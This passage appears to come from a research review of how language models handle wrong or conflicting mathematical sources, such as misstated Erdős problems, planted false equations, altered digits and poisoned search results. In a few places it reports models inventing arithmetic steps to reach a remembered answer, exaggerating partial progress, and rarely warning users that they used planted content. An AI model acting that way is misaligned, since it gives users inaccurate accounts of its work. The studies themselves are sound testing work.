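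In autumn 2025, Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 a link to or screenshot of each problem listed as open, and told it to search for a solution or partial progress despite the label. It found that ten of the problems had already been solved and that ten others had partial results. It also helped correct a misprint in the statement of problem 1041. The instruction to disregard the label probably mattered, since the model might otherwise have stopped searching once it read "open" on the problem's page.

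In two of the ten solutions, the correct source was hard to recognise. Problem 1043 is to determine whether a certain region defined by a polynomial always has a projection of length at most 2 onto some line. The answer was in a brief side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. Even the published review of the 1961 paper missed this comment.

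Problem 515 is about functions of a complex variable. The paper that solves it mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, and proves a more general result about subharmonic functions. Problem 515 needs this result for the logarithm of |f(z)|, which falls to minus infinity wherever f(z) is zero, so the result applies only if the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows such points. GPT-5 helped to find the passages that show it does.

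Sawhney and Sellke found the references generally accurate and saw no case in which GPT-5 reported a solution it had not found, though it sometimes exaggerated partial progress. Other mathematicians then began posting failed searches by GPT-5 and similar models on the site, as weak evidence that a problem was open. They were probably right to treat this evidence as weak, because a review by Google DeepMind soon found more problems on the list that had already been solved.

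### What Google DeepMind's review found

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 test of a research system called Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia uses Google's Gemini Deep Think model to write a solution and then checks its own work in ordinary language. Human mathematicians graded the 212 answers it considered potentially correct, but could not give a clear verdict on 12 of them, often because the question was too open-ended.

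Of the other 200 answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The remaining 50 were valid proofs of a different, usually much easier, statement.

Nine of the 13 successes were already in the literature. Aletheia had itself found the published solution for five of them. For the other four, it produced a proof, and people later found an earlier solution. That left four new results, two of which settled only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues had at one stage counted nine new results, but the number fell as they and outside experts found earlier solutions. They spent more time checking the literature and the intended meaning of each problem than on any other step.

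Problem 333 shows how a wrong status can spread. People on social media briefly credited OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with solving it, but the answer follows from a theorem that Erdős and D. J. Newman had published in 1977, before Erdős asked the question. Aletheia had already found that paper, and the DeepMind team corrected the record on Bloom's site. Aletheia also solved problem 397 with a simple counterexample, but the problem turned out to be a variant of one from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

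The result of 13 out of 700 is a poor measure of how well Aletheia proves theorems, because problems with the same label were very different tasks. Some of the 700 needed only the right reference, and others were misstated.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Most of the 50 misdirected proofs arose because Aletheia gave a technical term a different, equally valid meaning from the one used on Bloom's site. The site has a page of definitions, but Feng and colleagues had not given it to Aletheia. For example, "convolution", a way of combining two sequences, can be additive or Dirichlet, and a proof about one version may not apply to the other. To get the sixth term, the additive version pairs positions that add to 6, such as 2 and 4, while the Dirichlet version pairs positions that multiply to 6, such as 2 and 3.

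A search tool could easily return the page with the problem but not the separate page with the definitions. The extract would then be incomplete for the model, even if a regular reader of the site could understand it.

In other cases the statement itself was wrong, because the site or Erdős's own writings contained an error or omission. Problem 75, for example, was missing a condition, and the omission was very hard to notice. The problem concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that no two joined points have the same colour. The problem asks for a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, in which every large finite part contains a big set of points with no lines between them.

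Aletheia solved this problem correctly by applying a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. Outside experts then pointed out that the intended problem also requires the graph itself to have only ℵ₁ points. Allowing larger graphs makes it easier to find an example. The site had accurately copied the statement from a 1995 paper by Erdős, which contained the mistake. Erdős had stated the problem correctly in two other papers, so someone would have had to compare the versions to find the mistake.

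The word "density" caused similar trouble in problem 741, according to a footnote in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). The density of a set of whole numbers is the value that the share of numbers up to N belonging to the set approaches as N grows. For some sets, this share never settles on one value. The upper density is the highest level the share keeps coming back to, and the lower density is the lowest. One part of the problem doesn't specify whether it means exact, upper or lower density. An AI system proved the statement for upper density and disproved it for exact density. The version for lower density is still open, but Bloom's site now lists the problem as solved.

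Proof assistants such as Lean don't remove this kind of error, because someone still has to translate the original problem into a formal statement. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, note that the software can accept a translation that is provable but differs in meaning from the original. A proof assistant would have accepted a proof of problem 75 as listed.

The 50 misdirected proofs are 79% of Aletheia's technically correct answers, but this doesn't mean 79% of the site's entries are faulty or ambiguous. Misreading a problem often makes it trivial, and a system is more likely to solve trivial problems, so easy misreadings are heavily overrepresented among the correct proofs.

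These are the closest documented cases to a model being misled by a faulty mathematical reference. However, Aletheia received the faulty statements as questions rather than finding them during a derivation. No published case seems to trace a model's wrong answer to a particular mathematical page it retrieved.

### Statuses that change quickly

In 2026, AI systems began to solve open problems much faster, so lists of open problems now go out of date sooner. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gathers 12,151 records of research problems, most of them mathematical, from 62 collections. It marks 50.7% as open and 46.0% as "unassessed". The second group is large because many of the original lists, such as those from old workshops, do not indicate whether a problem is still unsolved. The "open" labels repeat the status given in the original list on a certain date, and Yao, Wang and Zhang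 did not check them.

From this material and other sources, Yao and colleagues built a smaller, carefully checked set of problems for testing AI systems. It includes 110 problems that were open at the start of 2026 and had a solution by the end of September. For 76 of these, the evidence of a solution dates from July or later, and for 55, the published material credits an AI system with the key mathematics. A page that was accurate in June 2026 could therefore be wrong about dozens of these problems by the end of September.

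The best-known change came on November 20, 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of primes. The method also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis. Mathematicians had already proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. Others, such as strong estimates of how evenly primes are spread through sequences like 6n + 1, assume the generalized version. Older pages state these results correctly but describe them as conditional. A model that relied on such a page might refuse to use a bound that is now proved.

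A source can also report a conjecture's new status but leave out a condition. In July 2026, Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a certain class of polynomial maps can be reversed by another polynomial map. The counterexample is in three dimensions and also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension. But the two-dimensional case, which Liu thinks is the one experts mostly care about, remains open. If a page just says that the Jacobian conjecture is false, a model asked about two dimensions could wrongly answer that this case has been disproved.

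Pages that announce solutions can be wrong as well. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, and according to Liu, about half were unverified at the time. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised another fourteen. Copies of the first versions may stay online, and a search could find them without the correction.

### How often mathematical references are wrong

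Nobody seems to have measured the overall error rate of mathematical reference works, such as online encyclopedias or tables of formulas. The available figures cover particular collections, and most concern the status of their entries.

GPT-5's search and the DeepMind review together found that 19 of the roughly 700 problems listed as open on the Erdős index had already been solved. That is just under 3%, and it is a minimum because neither effort could find every solution. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of OpenAI's release, but this counts only those with mistakes found in the first few days. Liu also reports that a checking system developed by Liu's collaborators found mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. These come from a list of selected results, so we can't use them to estimate how common such mistakes were across all 722 manuscripts.

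Yao and colleagues reviewed an early version of their problem set, which people had already checked, and had to change the status of six of its 90 problems (about 7%). They removed one because its answer was already in the literature and another because someone had refuted its supposed solution. The other four had been open when chosen, but mathematicians or AI systems had since solved them.

These percentages probably don't apply to the formulas on a well-known reference site, which many more people read and correct. They also don't measure how often a fault would affect an answer. Whether the index lists an Erdős problem as open may not affect a model's attempt to prove it, but a single missing exponent can make a calculation wrong.

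### Relevant pages with the wrong details

There is much better evidence from news questions. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six commercial chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each day, they used a language model to write multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in six languages, and put the same questions to every chatbot with web search switched on. The chatbots gave 12,600 answers, of which 1,497 were wrong. Three language models then sorted the wrong answers by cause, with these results:

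| Cause of the error | Number | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Found no relevant or sufficient content | 581 | 38.8% |
| Found a relevant source with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| Gave a badly formatted answer | 137 | 9.2% |
| Overrode the source with its own reasoning or beliefs | 123 | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 67 | 4.5% |
| Misread the correct source | 49 | 3.3% |
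| Confused dates or used outdated information | 27 | 1.8% |
| Dropped or misapplied a qualifier | 23 | 1.5% |

In the 32.7% of errors that came from a relevant source with different details, the source may have been correct. For example, a BBC article in Hindi gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English-language shipping sites gave 10–12%. A chatbot that found the English figure repeated it accurately but got the question wrong. In other cases, the source was about crude oil imports when the question was about all imports. Suzgun and colleagues describe the common pattern as "the model answers the wrong question correctly". A model that used a page about the square's D8 for a problem about the octagon would make the same kind of mistake.

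This figure is a share of the errors. Sources of this kind led to a wrong answer in 490 of 12,600 cases, or 3.9%. The sorting of errors by cause was also somewhat uncertain, since the three judging models all agreed on only 54.5% of them. For another 9.4%, each model gave a different cause, so a fixed order of priority decided which one was used.

None of these questions were about mathematics, where the shares could be very different. A chatbot can't derive the number of Indian sailors, so it needs the right article. On the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service, the chatbots answered 89–97% correctly with search and 51–61% without it. For a self-contained mathematical problem, a model may need no source, and it may be right to override one with its own reasoning.

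Suzgun and colleagues also tested chatbots on faulty questions, which are closer to the misstated Erdős problems. They changed one detail in each question, such as who had made a statement, and let the chatbots answer that there was not enough information. Four chatbots that had scored 88–96% on the normal questions scored between 19% and 70% on these. GPT-5 scored lowest and accepted the false detail in 64 of 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed the false detail in 78 of 100 but scored only 46%, so it often failed to give the right answer even when it recognised that the question was faulty.

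## Why a wrong source can override a correct derivation

When a web page contradicts a model's derivation, the model should sometimes accept the page's answer over its own, depending on how reliable the page and the derivation are on that particular problem.

### When deferring makes sense

Suppose the model's derivation is right with probability p and the source is right with probability q. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that a mistake is equally likely to produce any of the wrong answers. If the two disagree, the odds that only the derivation is right, rather than only the source, are p(1 − q) to q(1 − p).

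With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the odds are 0.18 to 0.08, or 2.25 to 1. Over 100 problems, we would expect these results:

| Derivation | Source | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 |
| Right | Wrong | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 |

A model that gets 90 of 100 problems right on its own gets only 80 right if it always defers to a source that is right four times out of five. Deferring corrects 8 of its answers but spoils 18.

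Under these assumptions, the model should defer to the source only when q is greater than p, which is often the case on research questions. If p is 0.3 and q is still 0.8, the odds are more than 9 to 1 in favour of the source. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (2026) includes an example about the geometry of certain surfaces, in which Claude Opus 4.5 confidently gave a wrong answer from memory but found the relevant papers and answered correctly when it could search a database of theorems.

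These assumptions can fail. Wrong answers are rarely equally likely, and if the source's answer is what a known mix-up would produce, as with the two meanings of D8, the model has more reason to keep its own answer. The number of sources also matters. In the example above, one page doesn't outweigh the derivation, but two independent pages that gave the same answer would be more likely to be right than the derivation. Copies of the same page should count as one source, though, and it's often hard to tell when pages share an origin.

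A model and a source can also share an error, for example because the model learned it in training from copies of the same page. Suppose they make the same mistake on 5 of the 100 problems and are never both wrong on any others. They would then agree on 80 problems and be wrong on 5 of those, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that an answer is right. When they disagreed, the derivation would be right 15 times and the source 5 times, which raises the odds in favor of the derivation from 2.25:1 to 3:1.

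Shared errors are common. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, had models answer benchmark questions, many of them mathematical, once from memory and once using only tools. GPT-4o's two answers matched on 83.6% of the questions, but about one in nine of these matching answers was wrong. Exactly one of the two answers was right on only 9.9% of the questions, compared with the roughly 30% expected if the errors were independent. One likely reason is that the model wrote the tool calls itself, so misunderstanding a question could make both answers wrong. The same is true of a model that writes its own search queries.

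Always choosing the tool-based answer when it conflicted with the answer from memory would have helped GPT-4o but badly hurt the reasoning model QwQ. In GPT-4o's conflicts, the tool-based answer was right on 7.2% of all questions and the answer from memory on 2.7%. For QwQ, the figures were 5.6% for tools and 33.4% for memory.

### False equations in the question

We need experiments to find out whether models follow these odds in practice. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) added false equations to 400 mathematics questions from four standard datasets. GPT-4 wrote correct equations for each question, and GPT-4o-mini then corrupted them by changing a number, replacing an operation or swapping two terms. The tested model received the false equations just before the question, described as equations "that can be used to solve the problem".

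In one example, the second and ninth terms of an arithmetic sequence are 2 and 30, and the task is to find the fiftieth. If the first term is a and the step is d, then a + d = 2 and a + 8d = 30, so d = 4 and a = −2. The fiftieth term is a + 49d = 194. A model that used the false formula a + 53d would answer 210.

The researchers counted only questions that the model had solved without the false equations, so the losses are a direct measure of right-to-wrong changes. They sampled new answers for every condition, which is why the accuracy without false equations is below 100%. These are the results for six of the eight models:

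| Model | No false equations | False equations | False equations, told to correct errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 85.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 95.2% | 73.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 96.4% | 56.7% | 69.1% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 88.2% | 55.8% | 55.0% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 76.9% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 40.7% | 26.8% |

Telling the models that the input might be wrong and that they should correct it helped five of the eight and made the other three worse. Even with this instruction, all eight were 10% to 72% less accurate, in relative terms, than they had been without the false equations.

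Feng and colleagues then used a language model to check the working. Without the instruction, the models tried to correct the equations in only 14.5% of cases. With it, they corrected the equations properly in 48.25% of cases, made a faulty or incomplete correction in 34.75%, and didn't try in 17%. Weak models were especially likely to replace one false equation with another, which may explain why the instruction hurt Llama 3.2 1B so much.

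The researchers tested when a correction helps by inserting one at different points in the working of three smaller Llama models. A correction at the first step that included the right equations raised the 11-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 38% to about 77%, compared with 88% without false equations. Corrections in the first tenth of the steps helped most. For the smallest model, a late correction could be worse than none. By then, the text already contained steps that used the false equation, and the model continued from both those steps and the correction.

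These results only partly apply to search during reasoning. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. The errors also came from the user, who appeared to be asking the model to use them. Explicitly telling the models to follow the equations produced about the same accuracy as giving no instruction. A search result comes with no such request, and it may arrive after the model has done much of the derivation. The timing results suggest that a model should check a formula as soon as it arrives, but the study didn't include errors that arrived midway.

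### One altered digit

Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, tested five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. They took correct working by DeepSeek-R1 and changed digits only in the results. They then gave each model the problem and the altered working, which they presented as the model's own "previous thought". They tested each model only on problems it could solve by itself.

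In one example, the correct product of 38,697,082 and 4,133,991 is 159,973,388,714,262. The researchers changed a single digit to make it 159,973,389,714,262. The model worked through the multiplication again and correctly reached the last step, which was to add 38,697,082 to 159,973,350,017,180. It then wrote the altered number as the sum, which is too large by exactly a million.

A quick check of remainders would have exposed this. The two factors leave remainders of 7 and 3 when divided by 9, so their product must leave the same remainder as 21, which is 3, but the altered number leaves 4.

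The researchers also altered one digit in the working for six word problems. They scored the models on a scale from 0.5, meaning that a model never adopted the altered digit, to 1, meaning that it always did. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao all scored 1.00, o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini scored 0.50. Telling the models that the previous thinking was wrong and should be ignored lowered DeepSeek-R1's score only to 0.83, didn't change the scores of Kimi k1.5 or Doubao, and raised o3-mini's to 0.75. DeepSeek-R1 fully resisted the altered digit only when the researchers forced its output to begin with a statement rejecting its earlier working.

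Six problems are far too few to compare models, and the strange result for o3-mini may be due to chance. But the multiplication example shows that a model can carry out a correct derivation and still copy a wrong result at the end. In the arithmetic problems, wrong results generally misled models less often as the number of altered digits rose from one to six.

This could happen during a search if a page contained sound working with one misprinted result. It could also happen if a system like Search-o1 condensed its sources badly, since the same model writes the condensed passage. However, the models may have been more likely to accept text labelled as their own thinking, and an ordinary web page has no such label.

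A remembered answer can also override a correct derivation, even without any outside text. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes a test in which researchers rewrote known problems so that their answers changed. In one case, the answer changed from 20 to −1. The model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, objected that a number of feet can't be negative, and then wrote 100 − |−1| = 20, although the left side equals 99. The model had evidently seen the original problem in training, and it made up a step to reach the familiar answer.

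Models can also work backward from a given answer when asked to. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), researchers gave models a wrong answer and asked for the reasoning a student might have used to reach it. The models often solved the problem correctly and then added an unjustified operation at the end. One derived 18 and then revised the calculation to get 36. Nobody asks a model to justify a search result this way, but the example shows how easily a model can write working that leads to a number it already has.

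### Noisy search results

In *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 254 factual questions that tend to return conflicting or unhelpful results in real searches, and tested models on them. The hardest 111 are those that several models without reasoning training, including GPT-4.1, failed in all of their 10 to 15 attempts.

On the full set, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 22.4% of questions correctly (57) without search and 11.0% (28) when the prompt included Google results. With those results, it therefore got at least 29 of the original 57 wrong, or about half. A separate comparison in the same paper shows a smaller drop for this model, from 19.3% to 15.4%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

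Most of the loss was on questions where the model had little need for new information. Accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change, but rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%, on those whose answers change within a year. We would expect this from a model that defers too readily to sources, because its own answers are more often correct on old facts (p is higher), so a noisy source can spoil more correct answers.

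DeepSeek-R1 lost some answers for reasons other than believing a false page. Its accuracy fell from 20.9% to 9.1% on questions where the search returned no correct answers, and from 23.6% to 12.5% where it returned a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. The model also declined to answer more often than OpenAI's models did. When it received only a page that supported the correct answer, it was right 49.2% of the time, so it often failed to use good sources too.

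Some reasoning models scored higher with search. Qwen3-235B improved from 4.3% to 11.4% with the same kind of search results, though it had few correct answers to lose. GPT-5, which ran its own searches, improved from 37.8% to 63.8%, but Pham and colleagues tested it after publishing the questions, so it may have found some of the answers online. Still, training a model to search seems likely to help it handle bad results, since DeepSeek-R1 didn't choose its queries and couldn't search again.

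More reasoning didn't reliably help on the 111 hardest questions. At low, medium and high reasoning settings, o4-mini scored 6.3%, 5.4% and 4.5%, while o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4%. The researchers suggest that a longer chain of thought gives misleading information more chances to influence the answer. These figures are weak evidence for that, because o4-mini's scores represent only seven, six and five correct answers. They are consistent with Xie and colleagues' finding that o4-mini's overall accuracy hardly changed between its lowest and highest settings.

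SealQA is closer to real searching than the experiments with planted equations, but its questions are about facts, which a model can't derive. Longer reasoning might well help more on a self-contained mathematical problem, where it could include a new derivation or a numerical check.

### Errors planted in search results

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that plants false theorems or faulty solutions in retrieved pages and measures the effect on models' answers to mathematical problems. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song et al., 2026) reports the closest experiment. It let 14 models search the web for answers to 418 factual questions, and used a language model to rewrite the search results so that each chosen wrong answer fitted naturally into the text.

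Plausible search results containing a planted false answer led models to give that answer 56.4% of the time on average, on questions each model had answered correctly without tools in at least two of three attempts. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey that had reached space earlier without going into orbit. On a smaller set of questions, the rate was 33.3–40.0% for four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8.

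Some of this deference may have been reasonable. The rewriting applied to all search results, so searching again would tend to turn up more support for the same false answer. If several pages were independent, their agreement should often outweigh a model's memory. But across all questions, the models also gave absurd planted answers 12.6% of the time, including cases where the results listed "11" as the German chancellor.

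A single false page can sharply lower a model's accuracy, even when the model can still reach correct pages. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) showed this by placing one plausible false page at the top of the search results in an artificial internet. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), models accepted a false claim 88.1% of the time when one of ten results was fabricated, and at least 98.0% of the time when five or more were. The second study did not measure whether models gave up a correct answer.

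Yang and colleagues also tested mathematics, but with errors in code output. They gave the models 300 calculations, such as multiplications and logarithms, and changed the numbers the code returned by 1% to 100%, sometimes reversing the sign. On problems they could solve unaided, the models gave the false result 33.5% of the time. On harder word problems with large numbers, the rate was 21.4%.

Individual models varied widely around the averages. OpenAI's four models solved 85–94% of the calculations by themselves but adopted 49–60% of the false results on problems they could solve. A model that rejects false calculations may still accept false web pages. Muse Glimmer adopted only 4.7% of such results, but it accepted planted answers from web searches on 59.1% of the questions it knew.

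Full chains of thought were available for two Qwen reasoning models. When these models gave a false result from the code, their final reasoning had usually mentioned a conflict (88% and 96% of cases) and had often included the correct value (73% and 64%). Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that used planted content warned the user.

On web searches, when the same two models gave a planted answer, they mentioned a conflict only 50% and 59% of the time, and the correct value 18% and 28% of the time. The difference is probably because a model can redo a calculation in its chain of thought but can only remember a fact. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) likewise found that when a document contradicted what models knew, they most often adopted its claim without noticing any conflict. For a mathematical problem, the outcome may depend on whether the model finishes its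 derivation before it reads the page. If it doesn't, it may never produce the number that would reveal the conflict.

Reasoning offered some protection. On questions it knew the answer to, the larger Qwen model gave a planted search answer 44.1% of the time when it reasoned first, and the version without reasoning did so 66.4% of the time. For the smaller model, the rates were 38.5% and 75.2%. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that reasoning models were more accurate under most kinds of conflicting evidence, although they may be more easily misled by conflicting text. DeepSeek-R1's large drop on SealQA is therefore not a good guide to reasoning models in general.

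### Users, web pages and a model's own words

A model may trust the same claim more from one origin than another, which affects how far we can generalise from these experiments. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave models the same wrong answers to trivia questions, attributed either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. Attributing the answers to the source reversed 45–88% of correct answers in seven of eight models, and in most models it had a larger effect than attributing them to the user. Hedged wording had the least effect in every model where they varied the wording.

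Researchers looked for separate causes of models' agreement with sources and with users by finding patterns of internal activity that appeared when either endorsed an answer. In gpt-oss-20b, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with false sources by 77.5 percentage points, while removing the user pattern reduced it by only 9.4. Two other models showed a similar difference. Training a model not to agree with mistaken users may therefore do little to stop it from adopting wrong answers from web pages.

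However, real search results usually aren't labelled as verified. When Yang and colleagues labelled their false results as coming from Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X, average adoption was between 71% and 72% for each label. The models abandoned 66.7% of their correct answers when a search returned a false answer, 71.1% when a user stated it, and 78.9% when it was in the prompt as background information. On factual questions, then, false answers from search were no more persuasive than those from the other two sources.

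For calculations, the models adopted 39.4% of false results when they came from running code, but only 0.2% when a user supplied the same numbers and 1.5% when they appeared as background information. The tests also differed in which tools the models could use, so the gap isn't purely an effect of the source's authority. Even so, a model that corrects a user's arithmetic may accept the same error from a tool. The study with false equations in the question could therefore understate the danger for modern models that use tools.

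The origin of a claim can matter less than how the prompt introduces it. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of a made-up item, with the option to decline. The model gave a false code in 14 of 24 trials when the code appeared in a tool result, but in none of 22 when it appeared in a statement the model had supposedly made earlier. In a repeat of the test, the counts were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24. But when the instructions announced the records in advance, the model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials with a tool result and 60 of 60 with plain text.

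In the altered-digit study, by contrast, models readily accepted errors from what looked like their own earlier thinking. But the tasks were very different, because the altered working contained mostly correct steps, while the statement attributed to Claude offered no support for the code. Claude also had no way to work out a made-up code, so the code experiment can't show whether a source would replace a successful derivation.

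### True theorems and ignored results

A true source can also displace a correct approach. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added true documents to search collections, each answering a slightly different question from the model's. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by up to 17.3. The study tested search questions, not derivations, but a page that uses a different convention for a mathematical symbol creates the same problem.

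*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) provides some direct evidence from mathematics. In a test on 40 problems, models received one or two theorems as hints. The researchers chose theorems that were common in a training set, without checking that they suited the problem. The hints tended to lower the accuracy of o3-mini and Grok 3 mini. In one example, o3-mini had started well with a substitution that used the problem's symmetry. When given a theorem about means, it dropped this approach and applied the theorem without justification, which led to an incorrect proof.

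Even a true theorem can override a correct derivation. Suppose a problem asks for the minimum of x + 4/x when x is at least 3. The expression increases over that range, so the minimum is 3 + 4/3 = 13/3, at x = 3. A model about to work this out could instead find the theorem that a + b is at least 2√(ab) for positive a and b. Applied to x + 4/x, the theorem gives a lower bound of 4, which the expression reaches only at x = 2. The model could skip the derivation and answer 4, even though the problem excludes x = 2.

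This test is close in subject to search during reasoning, but it gave the models theorems with the question instead of letting them choose. A model that searches for a theorem partway through its reasoning will probably find a more relevant one, and may also be more likely to use that theorem because it searched for that kind of result.

Models can also rely too heavily on their own reasoning. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied smaller models that solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. For all four models and four datasets, at least 15% of the errors occurred when the code had returned the correct answer and the model had ignored it. One problem was to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The code correctly returned 17, but the model kept the 18 it had reached by reasoning.

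Making models more sceptical of everything they retrieve would therefore prevent some errors and cause others. In the example with p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, a model that always kept its own derivation would still miss the 8 problems in 100 where only the source was right. To get those right without losing the 18 where only its derivation was right, it would have to find out which answer was wrong.

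## The same problems with and without search

Few researchers have given a model the same mathematical problems with and without search and compared the answers one by one. Most published comparisons report only two overall scores, one with search and one without, and in many of them the model with search could also run code.

### Counting the changes

The two overall scores differ only by the answers that changed:

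accuracy with search = accuracy without search + wrong-to-right changes − right-to-wrong changes

Each term is a share of all the problems. The two scores limit how many answers can change from right to wrong, but they aren't enough to determine the exact number.

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems without search and 85 with it. Search might have corrected five wrong answers and left every correct answer unchanged, or it might have corrected all 20 wrong answers and made 15 correct ones wrong. With these two scores, search could have made anywhere from 0 to 15 correct answers wrong.

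The same reasoning works for any pair of scores. The number of right-to-wrong changes can't exceed the number of problems the model missed with search, or the number it solved without search. If accuracy fell with search, there were at least as many right-to-wrong changes as the drop in the number of problems solved.

Even a full list of changes can be misleading, because reasoning models answer differently from run to run. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that it succeeds on one run and fails on the next is p(1 − p), even with the same setup. For 100 problems with p = 0.9, we would expect nine right-to-wrong changes and nine wrong-to-right ones. Someone who turned search on for the second run might attribute all 18 changes to search, even if it had no effect.

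Running every problem many times with and without search helps distinguish the effect of search from chance. If a model solves a problem in nine of ten runs without search but only four of ten with it, the difference is much more likely due to search than to chance. None of the mathematical comparisons below gives such success rates for individual problems.

### Davis's experiment

The most detailed comparison of this kind in mathematics used only 20 problems, which Davis gave to ChatGPT on June 18–21, 2025. Davis tested o4-mini at its high reasoning setting, with web search on and then off, and also tested o3. The problems covered geometry, calculus, probability, number theory and some physics. Davis, who is sceptical of AI, took the first three from earlier tests and wrote most of the problems to be technically easy but slightly unusual. Davis guessed that a capable mathematics student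 in the second or third year of college, with suitable software, would score 80–90%.

With search on, o4-mini solved 16⅔ problems, or about 83%. With search off, it solved 13, or 65%. The fraction comes from problem 10, which has three parts. These are the results for o4-mini:

| Problem | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| 8: circles that cross a spiral a given number of times | Wrong | Right |
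| 9: grid points in a star-shaped region | Wrong | Right |
| 13: shortest path around obstacles | Wrong | Right |
| 18: possible areas of part of a region | Wrong | Right |
| 10: three sets defined by rounding up | All three parts right | Two parts right |
| 3, 15 and 19 | Wrong | Wrong |
| The other 12 | Right | Right |

In percentage points, the accounting is 65 + 20 − 1.7 = 83.3.

The third system, o3, scored between 68% and 78%, depending on how much partial credit it gets for problems 15 and 17. It solved three (8, 9 and 13) of the four problems that o4-mini solved only with search. But o3 is a different model, so its score doesn't help measure the effect of search.

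A web page seems unlikely to have produced the four improvements. In problem 18, for example, a connected region with area 90 lies inside a square with sides of length 12. Two lines cut the square into three strips with areas of 72, 27 and 45, and exactly 45 of the region's area is in the first strip. The task is to find how much of the region's area can be in the third. The middle strip can hold at most 27, so the third must hold at least 90 − 45 − 27 = 18. Because the region is connected, it must also cross the middle strip and take up some area there, which leaves less than 45 for the third. o4-mini overlooked the crossing and allowed exactly 45 with search off, but correctly excluded 45 with search on.

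In problem 9, a star-shaped region contains six given grid points and a disc of radius about 1.44 around its centre. The intended answer is 10, because the disc must contain at least four more grid points. With search off, o4-mini assumed the centre was at the origin and answered 287. But the printed question lists one of the six points twice and doesn't ask for the smallest possible number of grid points. If the model received that wording, it had to guess what Davis meant, which could easily have varied from run to run.

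Only one of o4-mini's answers showed any sign that the model had used the web. That answer was wrong, and none of the seven references it listed helped with the problem. Davis doesn't identify the problem, but it must be 3, 10, 15 or 19, the only ones the model got wrong with search on. The model also got 3, 15 and 19 wrong with search off. So this search could have turned a right answer into a wrong one only on problem 10, and Davis thought the mistake there was probably due to chance rather than search.

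That mistake was in the second part of problem 10, which asks for all numbers x for which x times ⌈x⌉ is between 32 and 50. The symbol ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up to a whole number, so ⌈2.5⌉ = 3 and ⌈−2.5⌉ = −2. The solutions run from 16/3 to 7 and from −50/7 to −6. With search on, o4-mini gave only the positive solutions. Davis's explanation is plausible, because o3 made the same mistake and nothing suggests that a web page caused either mistake.

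The marking of problem 10 is also uncertain, because all three parts of the printed solution contain an error:

- The first part asks when ⌈x⌉ = 5x/4. The solution omits x = 0, although both sides are then 0.
- In the second part, the solution excludes x = −6, although −6 × −6 = 36 is in the required range.
- The third part asks when ⌈x⌉² − x² = 25. The solution includes x = √24, for which the difference is 25 − 24 = 1.

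Leaving out every negative number is a mistake under either version of the second part. But Davis marked the answer o4-mini gave with search off as right, and if that answer matched the printed solution exactly, it was slightly wrong too. So the experiment's only change from a right answer to a wrong one is not quite certain.

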